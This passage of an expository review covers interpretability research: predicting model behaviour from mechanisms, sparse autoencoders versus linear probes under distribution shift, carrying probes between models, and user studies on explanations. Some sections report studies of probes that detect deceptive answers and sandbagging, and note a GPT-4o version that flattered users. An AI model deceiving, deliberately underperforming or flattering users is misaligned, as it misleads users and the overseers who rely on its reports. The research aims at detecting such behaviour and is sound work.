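These results only seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups were predicting different things. Li and colleagues made one forecast per model about a general tendency. A by-product of learning a rule can support that forecast, because it shows which rule the model learned. Huang and colleagues made a forecast for every input to a single model. A by-product present for all inputs can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a step the model uses to reach its answer may go wrong whenever the answer does.

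Huang and colleagues also found that some features in early layers strongly affected the answers but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model calculates them correctly whether or not it goes wrong later. Together, the two papers suggest that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it, or the reverse.

A practical drawback of counterfactual simulation is that someone has to propose the algorithm first, which is easy for price ranges but hard for open-ended tasks. However, Huang and colleagues got some benefit from partial knowledge on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, where they used only the fact that the model picks an option and then states it.

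Causal accounts can also lead to new kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues cite Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who inspected a model's attention patterns and used them to construct a "visual illusion", an input they expected to make the model fail in a specific way. The illusion worked, which supported their account of the mechanism.

### Standards for interpretations

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations could become part of model evaluation, provided they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An interpretation is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or vary the inputs, and predictive if it supports forecasts about untested conditions.

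Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men, which would not. Sentences like those in the training data can't show which is true, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor could, because the two interpretations predict different responses.

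The training data in this example don't settle the interpretation, just as the bracket strings didn't settle the rule. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) similarly warns that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check them only on the data used to produce them. It recommends tests in which the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts no longer work.

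Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods and find that none meets all three of their standards. They rate attention as failing all three, which is hard to reconcile with the bracket experiment. Li and colleagues defined a hierarchical head precisely enough for anyone to look for one, and their forecast could easily have been wrong about the models they set aside. In the question experiment, they varied both thresholds widely, and models with the head still did better on average. The rating better fits the common practice of displaying an attention map and telling a story about it, which Lee and colleagues criticise because it produces no testable claim.

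### Small tasks and large populations

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions rarely hold outside the laboratory. They knew both candidate rules in advance and designed data to separate them. Engineers working with a commercial language model may not know which rules fit its training data, so they wouldn't know which pattern to look for. Individual heads may also matter less in larger models.

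The method also requires many comparable models. Researchers found the association between hierarchical heads and nesting by testing hundreds of transformers on the unfamiliar strings. A hospital with one classifier cannot find such an association from that model alone, and an association found in other models might not apply to it.

A more recent experiment uses realistic images but still needs several models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three of these domains and held out the fourth. For each class, such as "dog", they extracted a circuit, the part of the network that produces predictions of that class, and compared circuits across the training domains. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit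 for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and there are $m$ classes, a model's score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}S_{ii}-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}.$$

A model scores highly if it recognises dogs in much the same way in photographs and paintings, and recognises horses in a different way. With two classes, if the same-class similarities are 0.8 and 0.7 and the cross-class similarities are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is the difference between their averages, $0.75-0.25=0.5$.

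The rank correlation between these scores and accuracy on the unseen domain was 0.88. It was 0.58 for a measure that compares activations instead of circuits, and 0.73 for accuracy on held-back images from the training domains. *Inside-Out* also uses circuits to choose between vision transformers without labelled data from the new setting, and to monitor them after deployment.

In Banerjee and colleagues' results, ordinary training produced the least accurate models on the unseen domain and invariant risk minimisation the most accurate, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found no such advantage in a much larger comparison. If the circuit score partly reflects which training method produced a model, it might rank models less well when they were all trained with the same method. Banerjee and colleagues recommend using the score alongside conventional validation, because a high score does not show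 that any individual prediction is correct.

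## Whether interpretability findings hold on new data and in new models

Li and colleagues linked certain attention heads to nesting in particular models on particular data. Anyone who wants to rely on such a finding elsewhere has to check whether the finding transfers, as well as whether the model does.

If a language model can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones for both films and restaurants, its skill transfers. Researchers may also find a pattern in the model's internal activations that accompanies favourable film reviews. This finding transfers to restaurants if the same pattern accompanies favourable restaurant reviews, and to a second model if that model has a corresponding pattern. The researchers might then use the pattern to build a tool, such as a detector for unfavourable reviews. The tool transfers if it still flags the right reviews when used on restaurant reviews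 or with the second model.

The model's skill, the finding and the detector can each transfer without the others. A model might judge restaurant reviews well using a different pattern, so its skill would transfer but the finding would not. The finding might hold while the detector fails because its threshold no longer suits the data, much as thresholds set at the NIH failed on Stanford's X-rays. A detector might also keep working for a reason its makers never noticed, such as unfavourable reviews being longer in both collections.

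### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one, researchers run labelled texts through the model and record the list of numbers $x$ that it computes at one layer, often at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They then fit a logistic regression,

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

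$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Each label $y_i$ is 1 or 0, and the last term penalizes large weights. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. Training the probe does not change the language model.

A probe can only find a concept that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ by

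$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+a_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how active it is. Training adjusts all the other quantities to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term favours accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity. Suppose the activation is $(3,4)$ and the list contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The first two together reproduce the activation with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third alone reproduces it with a strength of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours the description with one active feature.

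Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the features leave out the rest.

### Features depend on how the autoencoder was trained

If an autoencoder's features are the concepts a model uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the much larger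 Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings, so a feature found in only one run may be real. The more serious problem is that failing to find a feature for a concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder.

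The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one series, 5 million tokens were enough for fairly good reconstruction, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the large run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Given Paulo and Belrose's results, two runs on the full 500 million tokens might not match completely either, so these figures probably overstate the effect of data alone. Still, they show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of stable features.

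The text used to train an autoencoder also affects which features it finds. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15–20% more variance than general-purpose autoencoders for the same models, and had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. A hospital that used a general list of features might therefore miss distinctions that its model makes. According to *FaithfulSAE* (2025), autoencoders can also pick up "Fake Features", which reflect the dataset instead of the model, when they are trained on text unlike anything the language model has learned.

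### Probes built from features

An autoencoder could still be useful if its features improved tools such as probes, which are classifiers trained on another model's activations. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn a shortcut than one that uses thousands of raw activations, so researchers expected it to perform better under distribution shift. This is the claim that interpretable models transfer better, applied to probes.

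Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features improve probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations. To imitate an engineer's choice, the researchers used validation data to select the best method for each task, once with the feature-based probes available and once without. Under ordinary conditions, they selected a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than when those probes were unavailable. Scarce data and unbalanced classes did not reverse the result.

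To test the probes under distribution shift, they changed the test data in eight tasks, for instance by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. They could no longer use validation data to predict which method would do best, so they compared one feature-based probe directly with logistic regression on the activations. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

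In one failure, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, though the language model itself could read French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English data but too broad for other data.

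Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 with a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, many of them disguised in ways that did not occur in training. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these new requests. Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar test data, but did distinctly worse on the new requests.

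Part of the reason may be that the autoencoder loses some information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions $\hat{x}$ instead of the activations $x$, its AUC was lower by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on shifted ones. So a reconstruction can look adequate on familiar data but lack information that a probe needs on shifted data.

The comparison also leaves out a benefit of the features. While preparing the data, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other differences before training any probes, which helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used a feature to discover that, in a collection of human and AI-written texts, the AI-written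 ones more often ended in a full stop. However, they could find the same shortcut without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most.

### How far the negative results reach

Smith and colleagues gave less priority to basic research on autoencoders after these experiments, citing other groups' disappointing results as well as their own. They did not call the method useless, but said that in hindsight they were unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe under distribution shift.

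In a discussion of the DeepMind researchers' post, Sam Marks argued that classifiers built from even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not generalise better, because the list could include concepts that make good shortcuts and a training algorithm has no reason to avoid them. Marks thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general, and that a fairer test of interpretation would let someone use their understanding to decide which features the probe may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a good method should still have found a concept as important as harmful intent, and that the size of the gap suggested this one had not.

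Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of the test Marks wanted. They asked one language model to describe the top eight features for a task and another to rank them by relevance, then dropped the ones ranked lowest. On two tasks this raised the AUC under shift by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. On the living-room task, removing irrelevant features could not help much because the relevant one does not respond to French.

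Linear probes are not always dependable either. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for signs that a model represents whether it can answer a question. On the training dataset, probes were about 90% accurate and the best single autoencoder features about 80%. Both did well on equations with missing variables, but on questions about celebrities the probe did badly and a few features did considerably better. The researchers also found features that worked well on some other datasets, but the usual search, which ranks features by performance on the training data, did not select them. So a useful feature may exist in the autoencoder and still be hard to find without data from the new setting.

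Other work is more favourable to autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that autoencoder features beat probes on most of its tasks and carried over between languages. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the paper's probes read only one token, while the features drew on the whole text. When they gave both methods the whole text on 60 of their datasets, the features did better 8.7% of the time. Better training may also help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changed the training objective and improved results on the same eight shifted tasks.

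Linear probes and autoencoders may both fail under some shifts in the data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers familiar concepts in combinations absent from training. A model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts have to overlap. A straight boundary that separates two classes for the training combinations may therefore fail for new ones. In a toy example, autoencoders could not recover the concepts in a new combination, but sparse coding could, because it searches for the best few features separately for each input.

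### Findings that held on new data

The strongest example of a feature that transfers comes from Templeton and colleagues. They trained their autoencoders on text alone, yet many of the features also responded to images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on both descriptions and pictures of the bridge. Many features, unlike the one for "living room", also responded to the same concept in several languages.

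These results show that a finding made with text also held for images, presumably because Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge in much the same way in both cases. They do not show a skill transferring to a new kind of input, since the model could already process images. The researchers chose their four main examples for their simple interpretations and did not present them as typical, so it is unclear how common such features are.

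Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a transferable part of a deception probe that transferred poorly as a whole. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations to detect deceptive answers in role-play, then tested it on answers about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Before training, they divided the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and kept the first 100.

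To test whether any of these components supported transfer, they started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUC on labelled answers from the new setting. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the setting. The components with the most weight in the original probe did not transfer well.

The researchers then tried to choose components without any data from the new settings. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play answers, described how the two groups differed, and rated how well that difference was likely to generalise. Nineteen components received the highest rating in two separate runs.

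| AUC of the probe | Reporting an insider trade | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new setting | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging. In a third setting, where answers confirmed or denied an insider trade, the original probe already reached 0.874, so there was little room for improvement. Nineteen components chosen for their variance did much worse in the two harder settings, so the benefit did not come simply from using fewer numbers.

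This is close to the test Marks proposed, with a language model in place of a person, and it suggests that an interpretation can supply information that training lacks. The evidence covers one model and one source of training data. The third row shows only that a transferable set of components exists, because choosing that set requires labels from the new setting. Yoo and Skapars also did not test the descriptions of the components by intervening on them.

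### Carrying a tool to another model

A probe built for one language model cannot be used directly on another, because the two models' activations have different meanings and often different lengths. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translating between the models' activations would solve this. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 ordered source-target pairs.

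For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models. Let the rows of $X$ be the source's activations and the rows of $Y$ the target's, with the averages subtracted. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, gives the map

$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

If $\delta$ is a direction that separates two classes in the source, $\delta W$ is the corresponding direction in the target, so only the source needs labels.

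One tool they transferred this way was a correctness direction. For each of 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the correct answer, then averaged these differences across the questions. The tool picks the answer whose activations lie furthest along this direction. They tested it on ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Another tool was a sentiment probe made from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

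They measured how much of the target's own improvement the carried correctness direction recovered,

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the target's accuracy without a tool and $E_{\text{native}}$ its accuracy with a tool built from its own labelled data. One model, Gemma-2-9B, scored 64% on ARC without a tool and 85% with its own. If a carried tool brought it to 80%, the recovery would be $16/21$, or 76%.

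| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar tasks from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled prompts from the tool's own task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, so the transferred probes were just as good with suitable prompts. Random directions scored close to chance on sentiment.

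The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the gain, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, and the ordinary prompts contained no answers. The map needed examples that included answers, not just questions on the same topic.

Armstrong and colleagues capture this with a coverage score, which needs no labels from the target:

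$$c=\frac{\big\lVert\delta\,(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X\big\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

Suppose the source has only two directions, $\lambda$ is 10, and the prompts' activations have a sum of squares of 90 along the first direction and 1 along the second. A tool along the first direction has a coverage of $90/(90+10)=0.9$, and a tool along the second has a coverage of $1/(1+10)\approx0.09$. The prompts hardly vary along the second direction, so they provide little information about how to map it to the target.

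If the two models' activations are linearly related wherever there is data, the angle $\theta$ between the carried tool and the target's own satisfies, on average over noise,

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the tool. The extra prompts raised the ARC tool's coverage from 0.58 to 0.83. If $\kappa=1$, this would lower the limit on the angle from 55° to 34°. Across all runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 on ARC and 0.68 on TruthfulQA.

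A linear map can use the resemblance between two models in the domains it was fitted on, but it is unreliable under distribution shift to other domains. Maps fitted on one domain averaged an $R^2$ of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47, while one fitted on eight scored −0.62 on the ninth.

Transferring an interpretability tool to another model is most useful when labels are scarce. The transferred ARC direction performed about as well as a direction built from 25 labelled questions in the target model, but one built from 200 did better. The method also requires both models' activations, which companies that sell access to a model usually do not provide.

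The paper's title is broader than its experiments, which cover tools based on a single direction. Armstrong and colleagues note that they did not test autoencoder features or circuits. They also kept the tool's task the same when they changed the model. A probe that relied on a shortcut in the source model could rely on it in the target model too, and score just as well there, as long as the test data contained the shortcut. Success in a new model therefore doesn't guarantee success on new data. To test both, researchers could transfer a deception probe such as Yoo and Skapars's to a second model and then try it on a different kind of deception.

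### Transferability as a standard for interpretation methods

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose that researchers include such tests when they judge interpretation methods. Their TRUST framework has five tiers. The first covers whether the model predicts well and whether the interpretation is faithful to it and relevant to its users. The second is review by independent experts, and the third is stable results that different users understand in the same way. The fourth is "scope transferability", and the fifth requires new experiments or real-world interventions that confirm what the interpretation suggested.

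A method meets the fourth tier only if researchers have validated it on at least dozens of varied tasks, stated clearly where it applies, and shown that it works in controlled settings where they already know the right answer. Sanchez and Yu point out that researchers routinely tested supervised models on dozens of datasets but often try interpretation methods on a handful of examples. The living-room feature shows why it matters to state where a method applies, since the feature's description would have been fine with the words "in English" added.

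Lipton listed transferability among the things people want from a model. In this section, transferability is something people should demand of an interpretation, much as Lee and colleagues demand that interpretations make testable predictions.

Sanchez and Yu rated four methods, and all of them met the fourth tier only partially. One was iterative random forests, which find combinations of inputs that matter together. Researchers have used this method to study fruit-fly embryos, human cells and heart disease, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions it suggested in the heart study. Iterative random forests earned the top rating on the fifth tier but not on the fourth, so a method can lead to discoveries before anyone knows how widely it works. Yu helped to develop all four methods, and independent raters might be stricter. The framework also gives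 some credit to methods that can run on many kinds of model, which is much easier to establish than whether their findings are right for each kind.

### Potts's reply to sceptics

Poor results like those for autoencoders have led some people to doubt that interpretability research is worthwhile. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several such doubts, including the view that neural networks are too complex to understand. He replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to study because people designed and built them.

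Others object that interpretability has not improved AI. Potts responds with cases where researchers studied existing models and used what they learned to design better ones. For example, they found limitations in how early transformers represented the position of each word, and developed alternatives that helped later models handle much longer texts. Such a finding transfers to new models because engineers use it to design them, even if the new models no longer have the flaw it described.

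Potts counts informal analysis of this kind as interpretability, which makes the list of successes longer. A sceptic who uses "interpretability" to mean the discovery of circuits or features could accept every example about word positions and remain unconvinced, because the two sides would be using the word for different things, as Lipton warned.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no study of its internals helped detect or fix the problem. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them.

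## Whether explanations help people with unfamiliar cases

Potts's successes came from specialists with time to study a model, but most people who use a model's predictions are not specialists. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggested in their survey that anyone who understands the relations inside a model can reuse that knowledge elsewhere. Researchers can test part of this claim by showing people how a model handles ordinary cases and then giving them an unusual one. Someone who understands the model might predict its output for the unusual case or notice that the output is wrong, and an explanation could help with one of these tasks without helping with the other.

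### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. For four of the groups, the model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula (a "clear" model) or only its predictions (a "black box"). The fifth group had no model.

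The two-feature formula was

$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000.$$

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers also chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The table shows average errors for the first ten of these twelve, which were ordinary apartments.

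| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
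| None | – | – | $331,000 |

People best predicted the output of the transparent model with two features. With eight features, seeing the formula did not help, which fits the earlier evidence that transparency makes a model easy to simulate only if the calculation is short.

Better simulation did not lead people to follow the model more closely, although following it would have helped them. The two-feature model's own error on these ten apartments averages about $178,000, well below that of any group. In the third experiment, the researchers measured reliance differently. People first gave an estimate $u_1$ without the model, then saw its prediction $m$ and gave a revised estimate $u_2$. Their "weight of advice" was

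$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, and the difference was not significant. When the researchers pooled the two- and eight-feature versions, people gave clear models significantly more weight. In the first experiment, however, people with clear models gave estimates slightly further from the predictions, so showing the formula had no consistent effect on reliance.

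### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments had too many bathrooms for their size. One was a real 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. During practice, participants had seen an apartment of the same size with one bathroom that sold for $849,000, so they had some reason to doubt that a second bathroom would add $350,000.

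The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models valued it at about $1.5 million. Participants had not seen an apartment with three bathrooms before, and apart from the real one just described, the smallest they had seen with two was 1,140 square feet. The invented apartment was never sold and has no true price, so the researchers' claim that the model overpriced it is a judgement, though a very plausible one.

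People with a clear model stayed closer to the $1.5 million prediction than people with a black box. On the real apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they were from the model's prediction, but those with a clear model made larger errors about the price. People with no model did best on that apartment. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave similar results.

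People with the clear two-feature model could apply what they had learned to the new apartment by working out what the formula would give for three bathrooms. People with a black box tended to guess too low a prediction because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. However, the clear model gave people no reason to think the formula was wrong for that apartment.

The formula did give the researchers such a reason. They read the weights, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the invented apartment accordingly. A readable model can therefore help someone find inputs on which it will fail, even if it does not help someone who is pricing apartments.

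### Information overload

In the third experiment, the disadvantage of clear models disappeared. Participants had estimated the price of every apartment before seeing the model, so they probably paid more attention to the layouts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the formula crowded the screen and distracted people from the unusual bathrooms. People might also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which was still visible when they estimated the price.

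The fourth experiment tested these ideas with 800 people and the two-feature model. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half saw a message flagging unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table shows participants' average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

| Apartment | Model's prediction | Clear, no message | Black box, no message | Clear, message | Black box, message |
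|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with a clear model again corrected the predictions less than people with a black box did. With the message, the remaining difference between the two groups was not significant for either apartment. The message also helped people with a black box.

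This shows that attention matters, but not that the formula overloaded people. A message that points to the problem could remove the difference whatever its cause. Another possible cause is that seeing simple arithmetic made the prediction more convincing. Overload should be worse with eight weights on screen than with two, but the number of features had little effect on whether people corrected the mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record how people reasoned.

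Their practical suggestions, which do not depend on the explanation, are to warn people about outliers, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the formula until someone asks for it. The warning requires software to recognise unusual inputs, and it may fail if an input is unusual in a way nobody planned for. People would then be as unprepared as the unwarned participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study of hospital tags.

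An explanation can point out what is unusual about a case. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis, tested explanations that trace large forecasting errors to unusual input values. The explanations helped users understand the errors but did not change users' trust in the model or their support for deploying it. The thesis suggests that a model could withhold a prediction when an input is too unusual.

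### Defendants younger than those in the training data

The tests with strange apartments gave each person only two or three cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) gave each person ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases to judge with a model's help. They trained linear models to predict reoffending or violations of pretrial release, using defendants aged at least 25 in one dataset and at least 26 in another. Younger defendants were the unfamiliar cases, and the models were about ten percentage points less accurate for them.

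People followed the model's wrong predictions less often for the younger defendants, but they also agreed less with its predictions for this group overall, so the change may partly reflect general doubt as well as any recognition of its mistakes. For these defendants, the combined decisions of people and model were occasionally slightly better than the model's alone. In a third task, guessing a person's profession from an online biography, the model had learned from long biographies, and people agreed with it *more* on short ones.

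Liu and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation. Some participants saw the important features highlighted. Others could also change the inputs, for example by making a defendant older, and see how the prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, the interactive explanations did not improve people's decisions, though they seem well suited to unfamiliar cases because they let people explore what the model would do. People who used them found them more useful, but were more likely to name age and race as important, less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model, and more often wrong when they overruled it.

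Other user studies have had better results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey, lists three in which explanations helped people identify problems in a model or its data. It also cites one in which explanations made novices perform better and experts perform worse, so results from people recruited online may not apply to doctors or judges.

### Teaching people how one explanation differs from another

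People can also go wrong by applying what they learned about one model to a related one. A doctor who knows how a model predicts diabetes might assume that a heart disease model gives the same factors the same weight. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) propose preventing this by showing users how the two models differ.

Each explanation is a weighted sum that approximates a more complicated model. If $w_O$ is the list of weights for the original setting and $w_T$ the list for the new one, an affine transformation connects them:

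$$w_T=A\,w_O+b.$$

If the new setting is a different part of the same data, $A$ does not change the weights and $b$ adds to them, which is called translation. For example, an extra thousand square feet adds $63,000 to the price of a small house and $240,000 to the price of a large one, so the change to remember is $177,000.

If the task changes, $b$ is zero and $A$ scales each weight. One of the researchers' models predicts levels of fine particles in Beijing's air (PM2.5) and of a broader class that includes coarser ones (PM10). In rounded figures, the weights for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide change as follows:

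$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0&0\\0&1.1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\1\\0.04\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.33\\1.1\\0.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone who knows the PM2.5 weights only has to remember that the first two grow by a tenth. Training penalises unnecessary changes so that most weights stay the same.

If the new model uses different attributes, $A$ maps one set to the other. Suppose the original model uses air pressure and the new one uses temperature. If $x_O$ and $x_T$ are the two sets of values, measured from their averages, and $x_O=Mx_T$, then

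$$w_O^{\top}x_O=w_O^{\top}Mx_T=(M^{\top}w_O)^{\top}x_T,$$

so $A=M^{\top}$. In the researchers' example, each extra degree goes with a fall of 0.7 units in pressure, and the weight on pressure is −1.8. The weight on temperature is therefore $-1.8\times-0.7\approx1.3$.

### What people carried over

Wang and colleagues tested the scaling method on 400 people and the mapping method on 222, with models of either air pollution or health risks. They left out the translation method because earlier work had tested it. Everyone received explanations for the original setting. For the new setting, people received either no explanation, a separate explanation, or one that showed how the weights had changed. In the scaling study, another group saw the original explanation again.

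In each of 20 cases, participants estimated the outputs of both the explanation's weighted sum and the underlying model, first with the weights hidden and then with any explanation their group received. They saw the correct outputs after each case. At the end, they tried to recall the weights and how the two settings were related.

To measure confusion between settings, the researchers compared a person's estimate $\hat{y}$ with the explanation's output for the right setting, $y_{=}$, and for the wrong one, $y_{\neq}$:

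$$\log|\hat{y}-y_{\neq}|-\log|\hat{y}-y_{=}|.$$

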